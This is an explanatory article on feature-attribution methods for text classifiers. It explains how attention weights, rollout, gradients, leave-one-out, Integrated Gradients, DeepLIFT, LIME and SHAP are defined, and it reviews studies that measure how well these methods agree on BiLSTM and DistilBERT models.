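# Disagreement among attribution methods and what it means for attention as explanation

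## What is compared when attention is checked against other attribution methods?

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input for its contribution to one prediction. In text, these parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the review "the film felt dull" and the prediction "negative", an attribution method returns four scores, and most readers would expect "dull" to get the largest.

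Attention weights are another source of such numbers. Many language models already compute them when making a prediction, so researchers could get them without extra computation and began reading them as importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, reporting that attention weights in a common kind of text classifier correlate only weakly with two other measures of importance. Interpreting that weak correlation requires knowing which quantities were compared.

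### A text classifier with attention

The classifier that Jain and Wallace tested had a standard design for its time. It turns each of the $T$ tokens into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the sequence through an encoder. In their main experiments the encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left. For every position $t$ the encoder produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state. A small scoring function maps each hidden state to a number $s_t$, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1:

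$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(s_k)}$$

The prediction then comes from the weighted sum of the hidden states:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $\theta$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the scoring function also takes a vector for that text.

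People read $\alpha_t$ as importance partly because the last layer receives only $h_\alpha$, so a position with weight 0.70 supplies 70% of the mixture and a position with weight 0 supplies none. Colouring the words of a sentence by their weights also makes a persuasive picture. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and Jain and Wallace quote the line as a summary of the common view. They omit its second half, which limits the claim to tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation, and so excludes sentiment classification.

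An attention weight does not directly measure a word's influence on the prediction. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the hidden state $h_t$ rather than the token at position $t$, and in a BiLSTM $h_t$ can carry information from every other word in the sentence. The weight also has no sign, so a weight of 0.70 on "dull" does not show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" or away from it.

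An attention-based explanation is a set of attention weights, raw or aggregated over layers, that someone interprets as importance scores for the input tokens.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights have to be aggregated in transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current large language models. In each layer, every position takes several weighted sums in parallel over the positions it can attend to, one for each unit called a head. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, which produces 48 separate tables of weights for one sentence. Using the top layer alone doesn't help. In their examples, the raw weights above the third layer were almost uniform, presumably because the vectors at different positions had mixed so much by then that they carried similar information.

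Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back down to the input. For each layer $l$ it averages the heads into one matrix $W^{(l)}$, whose row $i$ holds the attention that position $i$ pays to every position below. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because a transformer layer has a residual connection that adds the layer's input to its output, so each position keeps a copy of itself. Finally it multiplies the layers together:

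$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all the paths from one position at the top to one token at the bottom, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. People use the row for [CLS], a special token whose final vector feeds the classifier. Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, [CLS] puts 0.8 on "dull" and 0.2 on itself, while "dull" attends only to itself. After the residual adjustment, [CLS] gives 0.4 to "dull" and 0.6 to itself. The rollout score for "dull" over the two layers is then $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.64$.

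Rollout produces one score per token, but it relies on strong assumptions. It treats token identities as if they combined linearly, fixes the residual share at one half without measuring it, and ignores the feed-forward part of each layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image transformers, also notes that the scores do not depend on which class the model favours. Rollout would therefore give the same ranking as an explanation of "negative" and of "positive". Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of these simplifications and offer a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a flow network and computes the maximum flow from top to bottom.

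### Gradients and removal

Most of the other methods start from the model's output and work out what the tokens did to it. Write $F(x)$ for the output on input $x$, for instance the probability of "negative", and $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$. A toy model helps to show what each formula does. It looks for two words, "dull" and "lifeless"; $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and

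$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Either word alone gives the full score of 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this shape to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its maximum. The review being explained contains both words.

The simplest score is the gradient:

$$\text{grad}_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

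The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the token's representation changed very slightly. In the toy model, it is 0 for both words because the sum is already past the ceiling.

Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the input itself:

$$\text{gxi}_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial e_t}$$

Input times gradient estimates how much of the output the token would account for if the model were linear with its present slope. Both words again get 0. The distinction between this score and the plain gradient has caused some confusion about the 2019 test. Jain and Wallace call their measure a gradient, while *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes it as input times gradient. Both labels fit because Jain and Wallace differentiate with respect to a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a single 1 in the word's entry,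 and multiplying by 1 doesn't change the gradient. They then take the absolute value. They hold the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so their score leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

Leave-one-out importance dispenses with derivatives and deletes the token:

$$\text{loo}_t = F(x) - F(x_{-t})$$

where $x_{-t}$ is the input without token $t$. The question here is what difference it makes to the output that this token is there. The toy model gives 0 once more, because when "dull" goes, "lifeless" still holds the output at 1.

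Leave-one-out is the simplest perturbation method, the family that scores tokens by removing or masking them and measuring how the output changes. It has several versions. Li and colleagues use the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their scores can be negative, as when removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved their BiLSTM's prediction. Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance between the predictions with and without the token, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. This discards the sign. Abnar and Zuidema replace the token with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it, and call this blank-out.

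### Scores measured against a baseline

All three scores so far give nothing to two words that plainly produced the verdict. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of everything. For text the baseline can be a sequence of zero embeddings or of padding tokens. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

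$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

Integrated Gradients measures how much of the change in output each token accounts for along the line from the baseline to the input. The index $i$ runs over the numbers inside the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the values for the numbers in its embedding. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. In the toy model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 afterwards, so each word receives ½, and the two scores sum to $F(x) - F(x') = 1$. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

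DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, has the same total to distribute but does it in one backward pass. It runs the network on a reference input, records every neuron's activation, and works with differences from those values. For a neuron with input $u$ and output $y$, the so-called Rescale rule sets a multiplier

$$m_{\Delta u \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}$$

which is a slope over a finite step in place of an infinitesimal one. A chain rule combines the multipliers from the output back to the input, and the contribution of input $i$ is its multiplier times its own difference from reference:

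$$C_i = m_{\Delta x_i \Delta F}\,\Delta x_i, \qquad \sum_i C_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

DeepLIFT calculates how much of the output's difference from its reference value comes from each token's difference from its own reference value. In the toy model, $F$ can be written as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Between the reference and the input, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of the output's change to the input's change, which is ½, so each word gets ½.

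### Many removals at once

LIME and the Shapley value extend leave-one-out by removing tokens in combination. LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It represents the sentence as a vector $z$ of ones and zeros, one entry per word, then draws many random versions with words missing and records the model's output on each. To these outputs it fits a simple model $g$:

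$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_t w_t z_t$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original sentence. $\Omega$ penalises complexity by capping the number of words with a nonzero coefficient, and the coefficients $w_t$ are the scores. LIME fits the linear function of word presence that best approximates the model near this sentence.

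Each word's score depends on how "near" is defined. The toy model's input has only four versions. If each missing word halves a version's weight (1, ½, ½, ¼), the best fit gives each word a score of ⅓. If all four versions have equal weight, it gives each word ½.

The Shapley value is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For a sentence the players are the tokens, collected in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present:

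$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what token $t$ adds to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the tokens of $S$ come before $t$ if the tokens enter in random order. The formula therefore gives the average amount that $t$ adds over all possible orders. In the toy model, the word that enters first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each word adds ½ on average.

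Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this into wide use under the name SHAP. They define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the tokens in $S$. They consider explanations that add a constant to a score for each feature present, and prove that, for a fixed definition of absence, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores and the constant add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual weights can break these conditions. In the fit above, the scores of ⅓ for each word and the constant of 4/9 add up to 10/9, but the model's output is 1.

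Exact computation is out of reach for real text. A sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, and the average IMDb film review in Jain and Wallace's data had 179 tokens. Hence the approximations. Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines $x'$ drawn from data, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, present it as an expectation over baselines and points on the path:

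$$\phi_i^{\text{Grad-SHAP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,a}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Deep-SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it, the method averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference inputs:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Deep-SHAP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[C_i(x, x')\big]$$

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, using a typical input as the point of comparison. Lundberg and Lee derive the link between DeepLIFT and Shapley values by assuming that the inputs are independent and the network is linear. Integrated Gradients can also differ from the Shapley value. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, it gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Grad-SHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients than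 to an exact Shapley computation, and Deep-SHAP is closer to DeepLIFT. The two methods in each pair share an implementation, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either is right.

### Turning two sets of scores into one number

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It takes every pair of tokens, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

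$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves and measures how nearly they lie on a straight line when one set is plotted against the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Take the review from the beginning, with invented scores:

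| Token | Attention weight | Rank | Leave-one-out | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| film | 0.10 | 3 | 0.06 | 2 |
| felt | 0.15 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| dull | 0.70 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |

Four tokens make six pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of the three pairs that include "dull" and on "the" with "film". They order the other two pairs, "the" with "felt" and "film" with "felt", in opposite ways. So $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33$.

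For Pearson's $r$, the means are 0.25 and 0.15. The products of the deviations sum to 0.197, and the squared deviations sum to 0.275 and 0.146, so $r = 0.197/\sqrt{0.275 \times 0.146} = 0.98$.

Both sets of scores single out "dull" by a wide margin, yet one coefficient shows modest agreement and the other nearly perfect agreement. Tau is the lower of the two because it counts a swap between two unimportant words as heavily as one involving "dull". Jain and Wallace used tau, as did Neely and colleagues, who averaged it over 500 randomly chosen examples from each test set. Abnar and Zuidema used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's $r$ computed on the ranks.

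### Why methods came to be compared with one another

People hope such a coefficient will tell them whether an explanation is faithful, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out data, and LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This is absurd as an account of how the two worldviews differ, but it was probably an accurate account of the classifier, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A colour map that highlights "dull" in a negative review has the opposite risk, because it looks right whether or not the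 model used the word.

People can judge faithfulness directly when they know the rule that produced the output. Lundberg and Lee, for example, told participants how a sickness score depends on fever and cough (5 for one symptom alone, 2 for both) and asked them to divide the credit between the symptoms. The participants' answers matched SHAP better than LIME or DeepLIFT. The rule is also easy to see in a linear model. If $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ relative to the baseline $x'$, and leave-one-out (with removal to the baseline), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the single-baseline Shapley value all return exactly this value.

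Nobody specified the rule that an ordinary trained network follows, its output is not a sum of separate contributions, and no list ranks the tokens by how much they truly mattered. That ranking is also hard to find by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model from errors in the attribution method and from the effects of unnatural inputs created by altering data, so they turned to axioms instead.

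Much of the work on attention instead used established attribution methods as the standard. Jain and Wallace chose gradients and leave-one-out because each has a known meaning, but they said explicitly that they did not regard them as "ground truth". Neely and colleagues call the practice that followed "agreement as evaluation".

Abnar and Zuidema, for example, evaluated rollout by comparing it with other attribution methods. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and compared the top layer's attention with blank-out scores on 2,000 test sentences. Raw attention had an average Spearman correlation of 0.29 with blank-out, and rollout had 0.71. The subject of the verb is the word that should matter in this task, so there was at least some outside check on the examples. They also compared attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a compact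 version of BERT, on 100 sentences from a sentiment dataset. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. A correlation of 0.13 doesn't show which ranking misdescribes the model, the one from rollout or the one from gradients, or whether either does.

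## What did the 2019 correlation test find, and what did it conclude about attention?

In their 2019 test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out importance, and they also compared those two measures with each other. The third comparison gave them a partial way to tell which of two disagreeing rankings was at fault. If gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed well with each other and attention agreed with neither, attention would more likely be at fault.

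### The set-up

Jain and Wallace trained models for twelve tasks. Seven were choices between two labels:

- the sentiment of film reviews, in single sentences (SST) and in whole reviews (IMDb)
- whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction
- whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey
- whether a news story is about business or world affairs
- whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes
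- whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic

Four more tasks involved answering questions, one about CNN news articles and three about short artificial stories from the bAbI dataset. The last task, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

The 2019 test mainly paired attention with a BiLSTM encoder. For contrast, it also used an averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding separately through one small layer, so $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. Two scoring functions for attention gave comparable results.

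For each test example the procedure ran as follows:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights and the prediction.
2. Compute the gradient score of every token while treating the attention weights as constants.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores.
4. Compute the leave-one-out score of every token.
5. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and these leave-one-out scores.

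Jain and Wallace held attention constant in step 2 to measure how the output responds to a small change in a word when the attention weights stay as the heatmap shows them. Leave-one-out doesn't have this restriction, since the model recomputes its attention after every deletion. The leave-one-out correlations were similar, so the restriction alone cannot explain the weak result.

### How weakly attention correlated

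The table gives the mean tau between attention and each measure. Where a task has several classes, slashes separate their values.

| Task | Mean tokens | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
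| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

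When two rankings have no ties, they put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all word pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.40 on SST therefore means that attention and gradients agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For the baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups, attention and leave-one-out agree on 52% to 53% of pairs.

Jain and Wallace also report how often the correlation was statistically significant, and those figures are easy to misread. It was significant for practically every IMDb review but for only 59% of negative SST sentences, although the mean tau was slightly higher on SST. Length accounts for most of this. For $n$ tokens, the tau of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of

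$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is about 0.17 for a 19-word sentence and 0.05 for a 179-word review. A tau of 0.2 would pass the usual 5% threshold in a typical IMDb review and fail it in a typical SST sentence. In the hospital records, where documents average about 2,000 tokens, even a very weak relation is significant.

The averaging encoder did much better, with values from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this is automatic. For a two-class task with the attention weights held constant, the gradient for word $t$ is

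$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \alpha_k \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the active entry of the word's one-hot vector. In the averaging encoder only the term $k = t$ survives, so the gradient score contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor, and attention is being compared with something that it helped to produce. In the BiLSTM, word $t$ can influence every hidden state, and its gradient adds up contributions from all positions. Jain and Wallace expected the averaging encoder to do better, and suspected that the BiLSTM's trouble lay in assigning weights to mixed hidden states and then displaying them over single words.

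Later measurements support their suspicion. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated the test and also scored the importance of the hidden states. In their BiLSTM on IMDb, attention had a tau of 0.36 with the gradient importance of the words and 0.77 with that of the hidden states. For leave-one-out, the values were 0.31 and 0.79. Some of the gap is again expected because $\alpha_t$ multiplies $h_t$ directly, but the results still show that much of the mismatch between attention and word importance arises between the words and the hidden states.

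### The control

Gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Averaged over the tasks, their tau was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. Jain and Wallace report these differences instead of the correlations between gradients and leave-one-out. Adding the differences to the averages in the table, which are about 0.3 for both BiLSTM columns, suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, meaning the two measures rank 75% to 80% of word pairs in the same order.

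The one exception they named was SNLI, where attention had some of its highest correlations with leave-one-out and gradients did not match leave-one-out considerably better. Attention also did relatively well on the drug reaction tweets and the diabetes records, where a few words strongly indicate the positive class.

Without this control, all three measures might disagree with one another equally, and the table would give no reason to single out attention. Later summaries often omit the control, which makes the argument look weaker than it was. Neely and colleagues attribute the 2019 conclusion to the weak correlation alone, and Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports only that attention did not correlate consistently with the other two measures.

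Written out in full, it runs:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they should correlate with other sound measures of token importance.
2. Gradients and leave-one-out are sound measures: each has a known meaning, and they correlate fairly well with each other.
3. In BiLSTM models, attention correlates weakly with both, and less than they correlate with each other.
4. So attention weights in BiLSTM models do not faithfully explain predictions.

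The control supports premise 2 and provides the comparison in premise 3, which together make attention the outlier. It supports premise 2 only to a degree, because two methods can agree by missing the same thing. In the toy model with "dull" and "lifeless", gradients and leave-one-out agreed perfectly, but both assigned zero to the words that produced the verdict.

The experiment does not test premise 1. Jain and Wallace present it as something "we might expect" of a faithful explanation. Neely and colleagues later describe them as making the much stronger argument that faithful attention-based explanations must agree closely with existing methods.

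### The cautions in the paper

Jain and Wallace state in the abstract that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". They base this conclusion on both the correlation test and their experiments with permuted and adversarial attention weights. In the closing discussion, they more mildly call attention's ability to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder, and list several reservations about the correlation test.

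Jain and Wallace repeat that gradients and leave-one-out are not "ground truth" and can be hard for people to interpret in a nonlinear network. They also admit that there is no objective threshold for how strong the correlation should be before attention counts as reliable. The control provides only a relative standard. It shows that attention falls short of the agreement between two other methods, but not whether a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is enough for an explanation.

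The most technical concern raised in "Attention is not Explanation" is that irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's tau. The paper opens with a negative film review of 51 words in which the model's attention is concentrated on "waste". The tau between attention and gradients is 0.29. But tau depends on the relative order of every pair of words, and "waste" is in only 50 of the review's 1,275 pairs. The other 96% are pairs of words such as "the", "movie" and "theater", so a tau of 0.29 doesn't show whether gradients also rank "waste" first.

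Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it does not. They also note that the averaging encoder's attention correlates with leave-one-out about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's does. These are good replies to the claim that noise explains everything, but they are weaker if unimportant words add more noise to the attention ranking than to the gradient and leave-one-out rankings. Jain and Wallace also concede that agreement might still be strong among the top few words. They saw difficulties in choosing how many words to count and in correlating two lists that contain different words.

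They also limited their claims to the models they had studied, mostly recurrent networks with a few attention variants, and left out tasks such as translation.

### What Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted

The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), came within months. It disputed much of the original paper but accepted the correlation test. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe it as a test of "consistency", mention that gradients and leave-one-out correlate well with each other, and call these experiments "convincing". Their objections concern the permuted and adversarial attention weights.

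Other researchers have sometimes confused who made which argument. Meister and colleagues credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that a weak correlation does not disqualify attention, because importance measures are not ground truth, but the caution about ground truth is in Jain and Wallace's own discussion. Chaszczewicz correctly reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter considered the agreement analysis valid.

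Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a check that involves no other attribution method. They took the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights for all words. The BiLSTM's weights evidently pick out useful words, but this check does not show whether the BiLSTM itself relied on those words.

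Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the BiLSTM with attention fixed at equal weights for all positions. The F1 score barely moved, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. The model hardly needs attention for these tasks, so they are poor tests of whether attention explains its predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. This may partly explain why the correlations on 20 Newsgroups, the lowest in the table, are near zero. It cannot be the whole reason, because attention on AG News still correlated with gradients at up to 0.42.

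### Agreement becomes a yardstick

Jain and Wallace used correlation to question an existing practice, but others soon used it to rank new methods. Neely and colleagues' examples include Mohankumar and colleagues, who presented a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as an advantage of their modified BiLSTM.

Abnar and Zuidema compared attention rollout with its variant, attention flow, by how well each agreed with gradients and blank-out scores. In the small transformer that predicts verb number, the top layer's raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with gradients, rollout had 0.54 and flow had 0.61. They judged flow more reliable than rollout, although the two correlated about equally with blank-out scores, at 0.70 and 0.71. Raw attention in the first layer, with no aggregation across layers, correlated at 0.69 with blank-out scores and 0.53 with gradients, about as well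 as rollout on both measures and nearly as well as flow on blank-out.

Meister and colleagues used the correlation test to assess sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero so that the explanation consists of a few words. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On IMDb, attention tended to correlate less with the importance measures as they made it sparser, and they inferred that sparsity may make attention less faithful. The evidence across all three datasets is more mixed. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that produces zeros, lowered seven of the twelve correlations between attention and word importance and raised five.

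Their transformer results complicate the 2019 control. With ordinary softmax attention, the mean values of tau were:

| Model and dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.33 |

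The transformer's attention agrees fairly well with gradients but poorly with leave-one-out. These correlations also limit how well gradients and leave-one-out can agree with each other. On IMDb, attention orders 16.5% of word pairs differently from gradients and 40% differently from leave-one-out. Even if all of the 16.5% fall within the 40%, gradients and leave-one-out must differ on the remaining 23.5% of pairs. Ignoring ties, their tau is at most 0.53, below the 0.67 between attention and gradients. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.51 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.61 on SST, also below attention's correlation with gradients. Leave-one-out is the outlier in these transformers, so the pattern that counted against attention in 2019 does not carry over from the BiLSTM.

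Researchers still use leave-one-out as the standard. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. On BERT, they judged LRP variants mainly by Pearson's $r$ with leave-one-out scores, which they call "ground-truth feature importance". By that criterion, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, beats AttnLRP. AttnLRP does better when tokens are inserted or deleted in order of importance and the effect on the prediction is measured, so the ranking of the two variants depends on whether leave-one-out is the standard.

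## Do gradient, perturbation and Shapley-style methods agree with one another any better?

The 2019 control that showed attention to be the outlier compared only two attribution methods, gradients and leave-one-out importance. *Order in the Court*, a short workshop paper by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), tested a wider set of methods on two kinds of model. The full version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), has the same measurements and a longer argument against using agreement to judge explanations.

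### Five methods and two models

They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with attention and with one another. The list includes neither of the two measures from 2019, so the experiment shows whether a control built from other established methods would have given the same answer as the earlier one.

Two of the five datasets, IMDb and SST (here called SST-2), contain film reviews and were also used in the 2019 test. The other three contain pairs of texts. SNLI was also in the 2019 test, MNLI has the same task as SNLI, and the task in Quora Question Pairs is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. To save computing time, Neely and colleagues kept only the IMDb reviews of 240 tokens or fewer, about 78% of the total.

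On each dataset, they trained a BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace's design and fine-tuned DistilBERT, three times each with different random seeds. For each trained model, they drew 500 test examples, scored the tokens with every method, and averaged Kendall's tau over the examples. For attention, they used the raw weights in the BiLSTM and attention rollout in DistilBERT. They ran LIME with 1,000 altered versions of each input and used the padding token for methods that need a baseline.

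The table gives the mean tau for the BiLSTM, followed by DistilBERT after the slash. "Related" marks the pairs that share an implementation.

| Pair | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, LIME | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| Attention, Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
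| Attention, DeepLIFT | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| LIME, Integrated Gradients | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.15 |
| LIME, DeepLIFT | 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.81 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
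| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP (related) | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP (related) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.56 |

The attribution methods agree well on the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT put about 93% of the word pairs in an SST-2 sentence in the same order. Agreement is much lower when the input is a pair of texts, and on SNLI no two unrelated attribution methods have an agreement score above 0.27.

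On DistilBERT, unrelated methods agree only weakly on every dataset. The highest tau for an unrelated pair is 0.29, between LIME and Integrated Gradients on SST-2, and most are below 0.2. LIME and DeepLIFT have a mean tau of 0.003 on Quora, so their rankings are almost uncorrelated. The type of task also no longer makes much difference, with unrelated pairs averaging about 0.10 on the sentiment tasks and 0.11 on the text pairs.

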